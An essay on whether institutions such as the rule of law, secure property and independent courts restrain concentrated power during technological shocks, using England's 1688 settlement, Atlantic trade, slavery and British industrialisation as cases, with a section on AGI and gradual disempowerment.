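# Durable institutions and self-government as a defence against concentrated power during technological discontinuities

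## The argument and its terms

A technological discontinuity is a technical change so large or fast that it alters who can produce, fight or govern before laws and habits adjust. Examples include the factory system and nuclear weapons. Such a change can lead to concentrated power, where a society cannot resist or remove a person, firm or small group that imposes decisions on it. One proposed defence is institutions, which are lasting sets of rules together with the bodies that enforce them, such as courts, parliaments and systems of property law. Supporters hope that institutions already in place when the change comes will bind those who gain power along with everyone else, and so preserve self-government, which is a society's ability to choose, correct and replace its rulers and the rules they apply.

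The argument has four steps.

1. A discontinuity gives some group, such as a government, an army or a company, a large advantage over everyone else.
2. That group could use its advantage to escape control, for instance by seizing property, ignoring court orders or cancelling elections.
3. General rules, secure property and independent enforcers raise the cost of escape. The group would have to break rules on which many other people rely, and those people would have the means and the legal standing to fight back.
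4. A society that keeps these protections can go on removing bad rulers and reversing bad policies, so it can correct its mistakes while it adapts to the new technology.

Most of the disagreement is over the claim that rules and courts make escape harder. Courts have no army, and a group that has just become much stronger than its neighbours may face few consequences for ignoring a judge.

### Rules, property and promises

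The rule of law is government by public, general and predictable rules that courts apply to rulers as well as the ruled. A mayor who drives at twice the speed limit, for example, gets the same fine as any other driver who does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) divides the usual requirements into formal and procedural ones. The formal requirements are that rules be general, clear, public, stable and known in advance. The procedural ones concern how officials apply the rules, and include a hearing before an independent tribunal.

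Gowder (2016) argues in *The rule of law* that the rule of law mainly concerns the state, because a state has overwhelming force in its territory and, unlike a mugger, claims a right to obedience. Gowder makes an exception for private power that comes to resemble the state's. In classical Athens, the rich could overwhelm ordinary citizens one at a time and had an interest in undermining the state, so the rule of law had to cover them too. A company with a decisive technical lead might fall under the same exception.

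A rule has generality if it applies to everyone in the same position, without exceptions for named people. A library's late fee is no longer general if every borrower is charged the same amount except the librarian's brother, who is exempt. Generality protects people against laws aimed at them personally, such as bills of attainder, which are legislative acts directed at a single person or group. It does not guarantee justice, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a perfectly general law can still discriminate. Gowder therefore sets a stricter test, under which the state may distinguish between people only if it can justify the distinction to all of them by public reasons.

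Property rights are rights to hold, use and sell a thing and to stop others from taking it. A family that owns its house can refuse to sell the garden to a richer neighbour. These rights guard against expropriation, the taking of property without the owner's consent or full payment. John Locke argued in 1689 that even the supreme power in a state may not take any part of a man's property without his consent. Philosophers still disagree over whether such a limit belongs to the rule of law, partly because they disagree about how people come to own things and how much one person may take.

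The argument also depends on property being secure for most people, because secure property for a few can itself be a form of concentrated power. The English planters of colonial Barbados held their plantations and enslaved workers quite securely, as the economist Daron Acemoglu points out in his *Nobel Lecture* (2025), while most of the island's people had no right even to their own labour.

A credible commitment is a promise that others can believe because whoever made it could not break it, or would lose too much by doing so. A tenant who pays a deposit commits credibly to leaving the flat undamaged. Rulers find such promises hard to make, and can lose money as a result. In a model by Acemoglu, an elite takes a share of workers' wages, and the workers decide how hard to work. As the share rises, the workers put in less effort. The elite grows richer at first, but past a certain point both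 sides lose. If the burden of effort on a worker grows with the square of the effort, that point comes at half of wages. An elite that could bind itself to take no more than half would gain by doing so. But once the work is done, the elite is tempted to take more, and the workers foresee this and work less.

One remedy is to create a veto player, a person or body who must agree to any change of policy. Another is to widen the franchise, the right to vote, so that the people who received the promise can enforce it themselves.

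A rule is self-enforcing when people strong enough to break it follow it anyway because doing so serves them better. For example, drivers stay on their own side of the road even when no police are around, because crossing over could cause a collision. Weingast (1997) applies this idea to government in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*. He argues that a democracy is stable only if its officials find it in their own interest to respect the limits on what they may do.

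### Who enforces the rules

A written rule restrains people only if someone is both able and willing to enforce it. A constitution can forbid a president to stay in office after losing an election. If he stays anyway, he is forced out when clerks stop processing his orders or soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. People easily forget this in countries where officials have obeyed court orders for generations, because enforcement is rarely visible there.

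In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) found that most accounts of law assume either a government already able to punish offenders or citizens already inclined to obey. Neither assumption explains how law arises where there is none. Hadfield and Weingast propose that ordinary people can do much of the punishing, by refusing to deal with an offender or by damaging his reputation. This works only if each person expects others to join in, which requires a common standard of what counts as an offence. A court or similar body can supply that standard if its rules are clear, stable, open and universal, since people cannot jointly enforce a rule that is secret or changes every month. On this view, the rule of law is a pattern of behaviour that institutions help people to keep up.

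The pattern can break when a ruler takes the land of one group and leaves the others alone, which gives the others a reason not to resist. An essay from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, names two sources of opposition that a leader must disable to destroy the law. The first is the public, which can act together in ways ranging from voting to rebellion. The second is mid-level officials and elites, who control such things as tax revenue and whether orders are passed on. A quieter method is capture, which leaves the text of a rule unchanged but removes its enforcer by bending a court, legislature or regulator to serve those it should restrain.

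*An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* gives three conditions for a constitution that enforces itself. It must set clear public limits on the ruler, rest on an exchange from which both ruler and citizens gain, and advance the interests of all the politically important groups. Rapid technical change can leave some groups outside the last condition. If a new machine makes a group politically unimportant, the ruler no longer needs its consent, and the bargain can continue without that group.

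That points to a different explanation of why past institutions held. Rulers have needed labour, taxes, and armed service and obedience from the people they ruled, and each gave the ruled something to withhold. Workers could strike, merchants could hide their money, and conscripts could desert. Perhaps rulers kept the rules mainly because they needed what these people supplied. In the wage model above, the elite stops short of taking everything only because workers can work less, so an elite whose machines did all the work would have no reason to stop.

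Acemoglu's distinction between legal and actual power helps separate the two explanations. Legal power is what a constitution assigns to a monarch, a parliament or a majority of voters. Actual power depends on who has resources and organisation, and on who can threaten violence. Together they determine the laws and institutions that a society adopts next. A discontinuity often changes actual power before it changes legal power. This has happened in several historical periods, which make it possible to test how much of the restraint on rulers depended on their need for labour, taxes and obedience, and how much survived when that need changed.

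### The narrow corridor

Strong enforcement carries its own danger, because a state that can restrain a powerful company can also oppress its citizens. In their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*, Acemoglu and James Robinson used the title phrase for the ground between too little state and too much. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) explains the idea and applies it to AI. The corridor runs between the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order, provide basic services or protect rights, and the "despotic Leviathan", a state so strong that it suppresses the society around it. Liberty survives only inside the corridor, where the state and organised society are about equally strong and each keeps pushing against the other.

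The corridor is narrow because both sides constantly try to gain ground, and because the right balance differs between countries, so no country can simply import another's institutions. Technology also shifts the balance from outside. Bullock and colleagues cite research finding that large manufacturing workforces made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, and so made democracy more likely. They conclude that the institutions of free societies do not necessarily enforce themselves. Such institutions are "meta-stable", meaning they withstand small shocks but may give way under a large one.

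Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, could give governments far greater powers of surveillance, or it could give private groups abilities that overwhelm the government. So a defence against concentrated power cannot rely only on weakening the state, because the state has to enforce the law against everyone else.

The same shock can also push two countries in opposite directions. Acemoglu explains part of this by the fear of losing office. Suppose that an elite receives *C* a year if it blocks a new technology, *A* if it allows the technology and stays in power, and *B* if it allows the technology and loses power for good, where *A* is larger than *C* and *C* is larger than *B*. Let *p* be the chance of losing power soon after the technology arrives, and *δ* the weight that the elite gives to next year compared with this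 one. The elite does better by blocking the technology when

*δ* × *p* × (*A* − *B*) > *A* − *C*.

If *A* = 10, *B* = 2, *C* = 8 and *δ* = 0.95, the elite blocks the technology once the risk of losing power passes about 26 per cent, even though the technology would make it richer for as long as it ruled. The same reasoning applies to institutional reforms. Rulers who care more about the future resist more because they have more to lose, and reform may be more likely when rulers feel safe than when they feel threatened.

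The rulers of the Russian and Habsburg empires fitted this description in the nineteenth century, when they resisted railways and factories for fear of unrest. In Venice, in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, a few patrician families responded differently, turning growing wealth into a monopoly of politics and undermining the institutions that had made the city rich. Acemoglu concludes that at such moments even small differences between countries' institutions can grow into large ones. This is a reason to build good institutions early, but it is much less reassuring for a country whose institutions are only fairly good when the shock arrives.

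### The argument applied to AI

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that sharing a law with future robots mattered more than giving them the right values. He had just attended a workshop where some two dozen experts mostly agreed that the robots must have the right values. A person who had to emigrate, he reasoned, would look for a country with peace, low prices and good opportunities to trade, and would care little how its inhabitants answered surveys about their values. Once machines far surpass people, the better comparison is with choosing a country to retire in, because retired people have few skills to sell and depend on neighbours who respect their savings. Hanson expected that people could prosper for a long time in this position if the machines used the same law to keep the peace with humans as they used among themselves.

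That condition would make the law self-enforcing, because machines that robbed humans would weaken the rules they needed for dealing with each other. It also assumes many machines, none of them dominant. A single supreme system, or a single owner of most systems, would have no equals to keep the peace with. A reader raised a similar objection in a comment on the post, arguing that a shared law has to include effective ways of preventing centralised power. Whether human property would survive in such a world is still in dispute.

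In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue more broadly that market economies under democratic government are the best system for the far future, including one with advanced AI and settlements in space. They argue against writers who think small errors now could lead to permanent disaster, for instance through gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in running them. Goldstein and Salib compare these writers to Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in industrialisation but wrongly predicted that only a radical break could avert them. Wages rose, and democracies built welfare states that nobody had foreseen in detail.

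They take the standard arguments for markets and democracy and ask whether the assumptions behind each would still hold. Some arguments become weaker, such as the idea that elections pool the knowledge of many voters, which loses force if machines can predict almost everything better. They think the argument from error correction becomes stronger, because policy will be more uncertain and bad rulers could entrench themselves for longer. Error correction also requires little of voters, who need only notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, without knowing which policy is best.

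They also do not expect present institutions to survive unchanged. If every AI had a vote, whoever could pay for the most computing power could create a majority, so they suggest capping the total vote share of AIs or denying the vote to those that only follow an owner's wishes.

The comparison with Marx only partly supports Goldstein and Salib's argument. Industrial employers and governments needed the workers Marx described, and that need may explain much of what the workers won. Goldstein and Salib respond to a related worry, that a government living on revenue from AI would resemble a rentier state, which lives on outside income such as oil sales and so needs little tax from its citizens. They also recognise that AGI could help autocrats. A summary by Forethought, a research organisation that interviewed them, lists among their topics the prospect that loyal AI officials and soldiers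 would free a ruler from needing a coalition of human supporters.

Paul Tucker, a former Bank of England official, approaches the same worry through history in *The fragile equilibrium of technology, liberty and power*, published in Engelsberg Ideas. He writes that technical progress and liberal government strengthened each other for three centuries, largely because of resistance, by which he means anything that reduces what rulers gain from ruling. In ancient Greece, the arrival of heavily armed infantry increased the number of people who counted politically. Firearms later gave more people the means to resist, and factories brought together workers who could press first for group rights and then for the vote.

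Tucker fears that technology may now serve "power without liberty". He cites research on China by David Yang and co-authors, who found that state surveillance reduces protest and that protest leads the state to invest more in advanced technology. If that loop is strong, spending on repression funds the tools for further repression. Tucker presents this as a possible reversal, and his evidence comes mainly from one country.

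AI has advanced quickly since early 2025, when Bullock and colleagues cited a model that solved 49 per cent of the problems in a test of practical software engineering and an AI agent that had found a previously unknown security flaw in widely used software. Even then, they advised governments to plan for AI agents that might take over many, perhaps most, of the tasks people perform on a screen. Such agents would give a single manager much more mental labour to direct, and a ruler or company owner who had them would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

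### The cases

Six historical cases test the argument, involving different kinds of shock. In England after 1688, the Crown needed to borrow, and in industrial Britain, the economy needed factory workers. Standard Oil was a private company that outgrew its rivals. Nuclear weapons gave a constitutional government an entirely new destructive power. In the oil states, oil revenue replaced much of the tax that rulers elsewhere had to collect from their citizens, which makes these states the nearest historical parallel to a government funded by the work of machines. Germany between 1920 and 1933 had a democratic constitution, courts and elections, and lost all three as checks on its rulers. The list has to include failures because successes alone could not separate the two explanations. In every success, the rulers might have kept the rules only for as long as they needed the people they governed.

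## England in 1688: how Parliament bound the Crown

When James I became the first Stuart king of England in 1603, he was expected by custom to "live on his own", which meant paying for government out of his lands, customs duties and feudal dues, and asking Parliament for taxes only for unusual needs such as war. This income did not cover his spending. In 1617 he took in about £450,000 and spent £486,000. Elizabeth I had already sold a quarter of the Crown's lands, and James sold another quarter, which raised money at the time but reduced the Crown's later income. Parliament offered taxes only in return for limits on royal power, and neither James nor his son Charles I would accept them.

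In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) describe the other ways the Stuart kings raised money. The Crown sold monopolies over established trades such as soap and starch, at the expense of people already working in them. James sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to create only a fixed number, then sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. In 1640 Charles's government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safety, which bankrupted many of them.

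### Forced loans and dismissed judges

The early Stuarts also borrowed under threat. North and Weingast list four forced loans between 1604 and 1625, and the Crown broke the terms of every one. In 1617 James borrowed £96,466 in London for one year at 10 per cent. At the end of the year he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He demanded renewal again in each of the following years but paid no more interest. In 1624 the Crown cut the rate to 8 per cent without asking the lenders, and it did not repay the principal until 1628. A Londoner who had lent £100 received £10 in 1618 and nothing more for ten years. By then he was owed about £92 in interest at the Crown's own rates, even without compounding.

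A king who expects to borrow again has some reason to repay. North and Weingast explain why this was often not enough. Wars were growing more expensive, and a king who might soon lose his throne cared little about his future credit. Lenders were also safe only while the king had nobody else to borrow from. Edward I seized the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale and could take their place. In France, Philip IV did the same to the Templars, a wealthy military order, in similar circumstances.

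England already had laws against much of what the Stuarts did. Its courts had declared royal monopolies over existing trades illegal in 1601, and Parliament banned them by statute in 1624. But the king could issue proclamations and enforce them through courts he controlled. The main one was the Star Chamber, which combined legislative, executive and judicial powers and could in some cases reverse judgments against the Crown. The king also paid the ordinary judges, who kept their posts only as long as he wished. James dismissed Chief Justice Coke in 1616 for ruling against the Crown, and Charles dismissed Chief Justice Crew in 1627. Over time, the judges came largely to support the king.

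North and Weingast conclude that the Crown could evade the law as long as it did not depend on Parliament for revenue. Higher customs duties almost balanced the budget in the 1630s, and Charles governed for more than a decade without calling a Parliament. He recalled it in 1640 because he needed about £300,000 for a war against Scotland.

The quarrel that followed led to civil war, the execution of Charles in 1649 and eleven years without a king. Parliament had abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, but the old pattern resumed after the monarchy returned in 1660. In 1672 Charles II stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt. In the 1680s the Crown issued new charters to many towns, which let it take the vote away from much of the opposition. Of the 104 members these towns sent to Parliament in the middle of the decade, only one belonged to the Whigs, the party most opposed to royal power.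 James II might have finished suppressing the opposition if he had kept the loyalty of the rival party, the Tories. But he turned on them between 1686 and 1688, which gave both parties a reason to act together. William of Orange invaded with a Dutch army, James lost the throne, and Parliament offered it to William and his wife Mary.

### The settlement, piece by piece

Parliament had long claimed control of taxation, and the Bill of Rights of 1689 mostly repeated that claim. One clause went further and made it illegal to collect a tax for longer than Parliament had granted it. Parliament also limited the income the Crown could raise without its approval, and soon won, for the first time, the right to audit government spending. A king who misused one year's money would have to ask for more the next year from a Parliament that had seen the accounts.

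The Crown could no longer dismiss judges for an unwelcome ruling. They now held office during good behaviour, and only a criminal conviction or a vote of both houses of Parliament could remove them. North and Weingast see this as protecting private property. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, thinks its purpose was narrower. The Stuarts had used obedient judges to win a few cases of great political importance, such as the one that cancelled the City of London's charter in 1683, and Parliament wanted to prevent more.

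The Bill of Rights forbade the king to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and the Mutiny Act of the same year also forbade him to form one without it. No earlier statute had contained either rule. A determined king could still have ignored both, since Parliament had no troops of its own to stop him. But Cox argues that he would have had to break the law early and in public, before his army was ready, which would have given his opponents time to organise.

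The ban on standing armies thus gave landowners and merchants a common standard of the kind Hadfield and Weingast describe, a public signal of when to resist together. Cox notes that such a standard matters most when one side struggles to act together and the other keeps trying to divide it, as the Stuarts did. Weingast has argued that the Revolution changed English government mainly by uniting people in defence of rights that Parliament had long claimed. Luck also played some part, as North and Weingast think the Crown would probably have won the struggle with a standing army in the 1640s.

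Parliament backed these rules with the threat of deposition. It had removed two kings in forty years, and the settlement set out the kinds of conduct that could lead it to remove another. North and Weingast argue that this threat helped sustain the arrangement. Cox disagrees, arguing that removing a king was so dangerous and damaging that politicians always tried something else first. He is probably right about ordinary politics, though the option of deposing a king could still have influenced politicians who hoped never to use it.

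William also gained from the bargain. Parliament agreed to provide enough tax revenue to run the government, which removed the Crown's main motive for seizing property and let William fight the large war he wanted against France. The settlement was therefore closer to self-enforcing than the promises earlier Parliaments had extracted from kings who got little in return.

Several things made it difficult for Parliament to use its new power as the Stuarts had used theirs. Only the Crown could propose spending and only Parliament could approve it, so a scheme to enrich a few people at public expense needed the agreement of both. The courts were independent of both. Nobody had rebuilt the royal system for regulating trade that Parliament had dismantled in the 1640s. But the designers of the settlement worried far more about restraining the king than about restraining themselves, and as the Crown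 grew weaker in the later eighteenth century, so did the limits on Parliament.

### What the lenders did

North and Weingast looked for evidence in the market for government debt, because lenders have to judge whether a borrower will keep its promises. In 1688 the government owed about £1 million, or 2 to 3 per cent of national income. By 1697, after nine years mostly at war, it owed nearly £17 million, or about 40 per cent. By 1720 the debt was more than fifty times its level in 1688. Yet the interest rate the government paid fell from 14 per cent on its first large long-term loans, in 1693 and early 1694, to between 6 and 8 per cent at the end of the 1690s and 3 per cent in the 1730s. When rates fall while borrowing rises this much, lenders have usually come to think the loans safer.

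The Bank of England, a private company, added to that safety. In 1694 the government needed £1.2 million and allowed the lenders to form the Bank. Investors took up two-thirds of the offer in three days. The Bank could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent, and it handled the government's loan accounts. If the government had stopped paying interest on its old loans, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, and the government would have struggled to use any new loans.

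Critics have disputed almost every part of this account. Sussman and Yafeh (2006) found in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt: Britain 1690-1790* that British interest rates stayed high and unstable for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars. The rates moved with Dutch ones, which suggests that lenders were responding to conditions across Europe. Britain also paid interest rates no lower than those of countries that protected property less well, and until about 1780 it had less debt per person than Holland. Sussman and Yafeh's earlier working paper, also called *Constitutions and Commitment*, reports that the extra interest lenders demanded for the risk of lending to the British government rose in the decades after 1688.

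Rates in London had been falling before then. Sussman, in *The Financial Development of London in the 17th Century Revisited*, used the accounts of the City's governing body to show that its borrowing costs fell by 3.5 percentage points over the seventeenth century, mostly in step with Amsterdam's. The City was a different borrower from the Crown, so its accounts are not conclusive evidence of how much lenders trusted the king, but they make it harder to credit the new constitution with all of the later fall.

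Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, accepts that the settlement helped but argues that lenders' trust depended on which party was in power. Most members of Parliament owned land, and land taxes paid much of the interest on the debt. These members could have gained, at least for a while, by defaulting and cutting their own taxes. Financiers held only 10 to 15 per cent of the seats in the House of Commons, but their place in the Whig party protected them. The party's landowning members voted to pay the debt, and in return the financiers supported them on religion, foreign policy and the royal succession.

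Events in 1710 support him. Queen Anne replaced her Whig ministers with Tories that year, and the Tories then won a large majority in the Commons. Shares in the Bank of England fell by 20 per cent between July and early November, and the government had to pay higher interest on long-term loans. In 1711 it forced holders of short-term navy debt to exchange it for shares in a new business, the South Sea Company. Interest rates dropped when the Whigs returned in 1715, although the war had also ended by then.

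Stasavage also compared 31 observations of long-term interest rates on government borrowing between 1690 and 1730, allowing for inflation, the amount borrowed and the general downward trend. Rates were about two percentage points lower when the Whigs controlled both houses than when the Tories did. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and changes in party control often coincided with the start or end of a war. The share price is better evidence because it moved within months, when the country had already been at war since 1702.

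His argument matters for any defence that relies on veto players. Several veto players protect creditors only if at least one takes the creditors' side. The Whigs controlled only the House of Lords between 1701 and 1708, but this was apparently enough to keep rates low. In France in 1715, by contrast, one proposal to limit the monarchy was meant to make the royal debt easier to repudiate, since creditors would have had few allies in a national assembly.

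Historians and economists whom Cox calls "minimalists" make the more basic criticism that the settlement contained little that was new. The Bill of Rights mostly repeated old rights. Parliament had gained legal control over all forms of taxation by 1660, and much of the improvement in tax collection came before 1688. The economic historian Gregory Clark adds that the Revolution had no visible effect on private property. If it had eased owners' fears of seizure, they should have accepted lower returns after 1688. Clark found no such fall in the returns on land, houses and other property that charities held between 1540 and 1837.

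### Cox's reply: the power of the purse

Cox agrees with these critics that ordinary property was fairly safe under the Stuarts, who in his view mostly attacked the rights of Parliament. But he thinks both sides overlooked what mattered most, how long each grant of tax lasted. Parliament had given James II most of his income for life. It gave William the customs duties for six months, then another six months, then one year, four years and five years. William always faced a date when he would lose over a fifth of his income unless he reached another agreement with Parliament.

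To measure the change, Cox calculated how large a threat Parliament could make by refusing to renew its grants. Suppose that a king receives *T* a year from taxes that end in *n* years and *P* a year from permanent sources, and that he discounts the future at a rate *r*. The threat, as a share of his yearly income, is

*T* × (1 + *r*)<sup>−*n*</sup> ÷ (*P* + *T*).

William and Mary received about £2,898,000 a year in the first years of their reign. Cox puts their permanent income at £692,000, which leaves £2,206,000 that Parliament could end. He assumes that Parliament could do so within a year and uses a discount rate of 10 per cent, so the threat was worth £2,206,000 divided by 1.1, or £2,005,000, which is 69 per cent of their total income. For James II the same method gives about 7 per cent, because he had few temporary taxes and they had between five and eight years to run. If William's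 temporary taxes had lasted eight years instead of one, the threat would have fallen to about 36 per cent of his income.

Parliament grew much more willing to vote money once it could quickly cut off the supply. Tax receipts had averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685. They were more than double that by 1695 and triple by 1700. The loans Parliament authorised also rose, from about 5 per cent of royal income a year under Charles II and James II to 75 per cent in the first three years of William and Mary. War with France explains some of this increase, but the figure was still 46 per cent in peacetime in 1699 and 1700, and it had not risen during Charles II's war against the Dutch in the 1670s.

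Cox argues that critics are wrong to focus on interest rates. A lender who distrusts a king gains little by charging him 30 per cent, because a heavier debt gives the king more reason to default. It is safer to lend him less, and for a shorter time. If so, new trust should first show up as larger and longer loans, and both the amount and length of loans did change abruptly. England had no long-term funded debt until 1693, when William gave up the claim that he could borrow on the nation's behalf without Parliament. It had £1.2 million of such debt in 1695 and £29.6 million in 1715. The argument is persuasive about the quantity of debt, but it also means that the fall in rates, the most striking part of North and Weingast's evidence, supports their case less than they thought.

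Cox answers Clark with evidence from roads and rivers. He points out that kings had little reason to rob charities, so charity land was poor evidence of whether people feared the Crown. The right to build a toll road or improve a river was more exposed, because investors had to buy it from the Crown or Parliament, and a king could sell a competing right to someone else. Investors completed about as much work on roads and rivers in the fifteen years after 1695 as in the eighty-five years before the Revolution.

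If Parliament cut off the king's money while his troops were in the field, it risked losing the war. Politicians gradually worked out a more precise threat. The king could act only on the advice of ministers, and Parliament would withhold money until he dismissed a minister whose advice it disliked. Ministers therefore had to answer to Parliament, and its control over money grew into control over policy. Parliament seldom had to carry out the threat. Cox regards this arrangement as the settlement's greatest achievement, although none of the settlement's main documents contain it.

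His account helps answer whether rules or the need for money restrained the Crown. Charles I needed money badly and still ruled without Parliament for over a decade, so need alone did not bind him. Written rules did not bind him either, since monopolies were already banned by law and the ban did not stop him. After 1688 war increased the king's need for money, and because Parliament's grants were short, he had to keep returning for more. The rules determined who could exploit his need and when. They could do little against a ruler who did not need Parliament's money, such as one with large oil revenues.

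### Atlantic trade and the institutions already in place

The English settlement came two centuries into a much larger upheaval that began with advances in sailing. In the fifteenth century, shipbuilders and sailors, mainly Portuguese, changed the rigging and hulls of ships and learned to navigate the open ocean. By 1500 European ships could reach the Americas and sail round Africa to Asia. In *The Rise of Europe*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005) argue that whether the new trade strengthened a country's merchants or its monarch depended on how limited the monarch's power already was.

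They studied 24 European countries at intervals between 1300 and 1850, and used the share of people living in towns as a measure of prosperity. Five of the countries traded heavily across the Atlantic: Britain, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain. They also scored each country from 1 to 7 for the constraints on its ruler. A score of 1 means nothing regularly limited the ruler, and 7 means bodies such as parliaments had at least as much authority as the ruler. No such index existed for most of the period, so they assigned the scores themselves, mainly from an encyclopedia of world history. A country's starting score is its average for 1400 and 1500.

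They then found that growth in Atlantic trade raised the share of people living in towns more in countries that started with higher scores. The estimated coefficient is 0.021 for each point on the index and each unit of growth in trade, measured on a logarithmic scale. The Netherlands started at 3, two points above the lowest possible score, and trade grew by 3.74 units, or roughly fortyfold, between 1500 and 1800. Multiplying 0.021 by 2 and by 3.74 gives 0.157, which means the share of people living in towns grew by 15.7 percentage points more in an Atlantic country like the Netherlands than in one that started with the lowest score. That is a large difference, because only about a fifth of the population of the five Atlantic countries lived in towns in 1800. Limits on rulers also grew more in countries that started with more of them.

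The proposed mechanism depends on who received the profits. The English Parliament blocked many royal attempts to create trading monopolies, so individuals and small partnerships carried on most of the trade. By the estimates of Acemoglu and colleagues, English profits from the Atlantic rose from about £40,000 a year at the end of the sixteenth century to about £500,000 in the third quarter of the seventeenth. Some of this money paid for resistance to the Crown. The Earl of Warwick, who made at least £50,000 in a single year from privateering (licensed raids on enemy ships), used his fortune and naval experience against Charles I. Merchants gave William perhaps £800,000 in 1688, enough for a sizeable army. Dutch merchants likewise used their profits to fight the Habsburg monarchy, which ruled the Netherlands until the revolt of the 1570s. Tax revenue per head in Holland rose nearly fivefold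 between 1575 and 1610, and most of the money came from a population now ruled by merchants.

In Portugal the royal navy served as the merchant fleet, and traders had to sell all spices through a royal house in Lisbon. The Spanish Crown ran its colonial trade through an agency in Seville. Monarchs and their allies took most of the early profits in both countries, and no group of independent merchants became strong enough to demand reform. France was an intermediate case. Some Protestant merchants grew rich from early Atlantic trade, but the monarchy defeated them and kept much of the overseas trade for itself.

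The evidence is thinner than the number of observations suggests. Only five countries traded heavily across the Atlantic, and the result depends mostly on comparing two of them with the other three. England and the Netherlands differed from Spain and Portugal in many ways besides their medieval parliaments, and observing the same five countries at more dates does not remove those differences. In the 2002 version of *The Rise of Europe*, Acemoglu and colleagues called their explanation speculative.

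The index is also open to hindsight bias, because whoever scores Spain in 1500 already knows how absolute its kings became. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that people may dispute particular scores but that the general pattern is uncontroversial. Henriques and Palma (2021) have since challenged that pattern in *Comparative European Institutions and the Little Divergence, 1385-1800*, using measurable evidence such as how often parliaments met, how often rulers imposed extraordinary taxes or debased the coinage, and how much interest they paid. They found no evidence that Spain and Portugal had worse political institutions than England before the English Civil War.

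Equitable Growth's *How Key Was the Seventeenth-Eighteenth Century Commercial Revolution to the Eighteenth-Nineteenth Century* (2014) goes further and suggests that Spain, if anything, had the weaker crown in 1500. Aragon had strong traditions of representative government, and Castile had powerful nobles, military orders and a great guild of sheep owners. Constitutional resistance to the king was normal in Spanish politics, whereas people who resisted the Tudors in England tended to be executed. One of the post's several guesses about why the two countries then diverged is that wealth reached them in different forms. American silver arrived in Seville as money the king could spend at once, while English ships brought home goods, which produced revenue for the king only if a thriving merchant community traded them.

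If that guess is right, English kings came to respect merchants partly because they could not collect the new wealth without them, while Spanish kings had less reason to. Medieval institutions may still have mattered by keeping trade out of the Crown's control, and five countries are too few to say how much each cause contributed. Good institutions may not be enough to ensure that a new source of wealth spreads power more widely, since much also depends on who handles that wealth.

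### Whom the rules left out

The merchants who grew rich from Atlantic trade included slave traders and colonial planters. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the new political institutions as oligarchic because they gave power to wealthy merchants and landowners and did not protect everyone's rights. Most people in England had no vote, and Parliament widened the franchise only much later. Secure property rights added to the danger for enslaved Africans, because English traders and planters held them as property.

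English merchants began to take over the Atlantic slave trade in the 1650s. Slave traders benefited in particular from the laws that reserved colonial trade for English ships and from the attack on royal monopolies. Under the Stuarts, the Royal African Company had held the sole right to trade with West Africa. In 1698 Parliament ended this royal monopoly by opening the trade to any English merchant who paid a duty, which allowed many more merchants to ship enslaved people across the ocean.

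Colonial law treated enslaved people as property. Owners could sell them, leave them to their children or offer them as security for a loan, and the courts enforced these arrangements. More reliable courts raised the market value of enslaved people, because a lender could count on seizing them if the planter failed to pay.

In 1833 Parliament passed an act to abolish slavery in most of the British Empire, and it treated abolition as a taking of property that required compensation. It paid the owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending, and paid nothing to the people it freed. Most of them had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", unpaid for most of the week, until 1838. The government was able to borrow most of the £20 million because lenders had trusted Parliament to repay for well over a century.

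By the standards of the 1689 settlement this was a success, since Parliament did not expropriate even a group it had come to see as doing wrong. Secure property protects those whom the law recognises as owners, against the state and against everyone else. It can protect everyone only if everyone can own things, starting with their own labour, and can go to court to defend them. When a parliament that excludes most people decides what counts as property, strong courts may make an injustice last longer. Parliament did correct the error in this case, but it took 145 years from the Revolution and compensated the wrong people.

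Slavery also shows a limit to the explanation based on need. Planters depended entirely on the labour of the people they enslaved, but this won the enslaved no rights, because owners used violence to force them to work. At the end of 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica refused to work, and the protest became a revolt. The colonial authorities crushed it and executed hundreds. The revolt helped to persuade Parliament that slavery could not continue, and the abolition act followed within two years.

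## Britain's industrialisation: how the vote widened

The settlement of 1688 protected people who owned property, and most of them had some voice in Parliament. A century later, manufacturers, first in cotton, began moving work from cottages and small workshops into factories whose machines ran on water power and later on steam. The factory owners made fortunes, while almost none of their workers could vote. By the end of the nineteenth century Parliament had given most men the vote, which makes this the most encouraging of the six historical cases. But employers needed workers throughout the period, so the outcome may owe as much to that need as to Britain's institutions.

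### Engels' pause

Industrialisation hurt some craft workers later than others. Mechanical spinning made yarn cheap in the late eighteenth century, and handloom weavers, who wove it into cloth at home, did very well for some years. Then newcomers crowded into the trade and manufacturers adopted the power loom. By the late 1820s handloom weavers earned well under half of what they had earned at the start of the century.

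The average wage did better than that, but it fell far behind output. Allen (2009) finds in *Engels' pause* that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the average wage, adjusted for prices, rose by only 12 per cent. In the worst years, from 1800 to 1830, output per worker grew by 0.63 per cent a year and the real wage did not grow. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, who described the misery of English workers in 1845.

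Most of the difference went to the owners of capital. Their share of national income rose from about 20 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 40 per cent in the mid-nineteenth, while labour's share fell from about 60 per cent to about 50 per cent. The yearly return on capital rose from about 10 per cent to more than 20 per cent.

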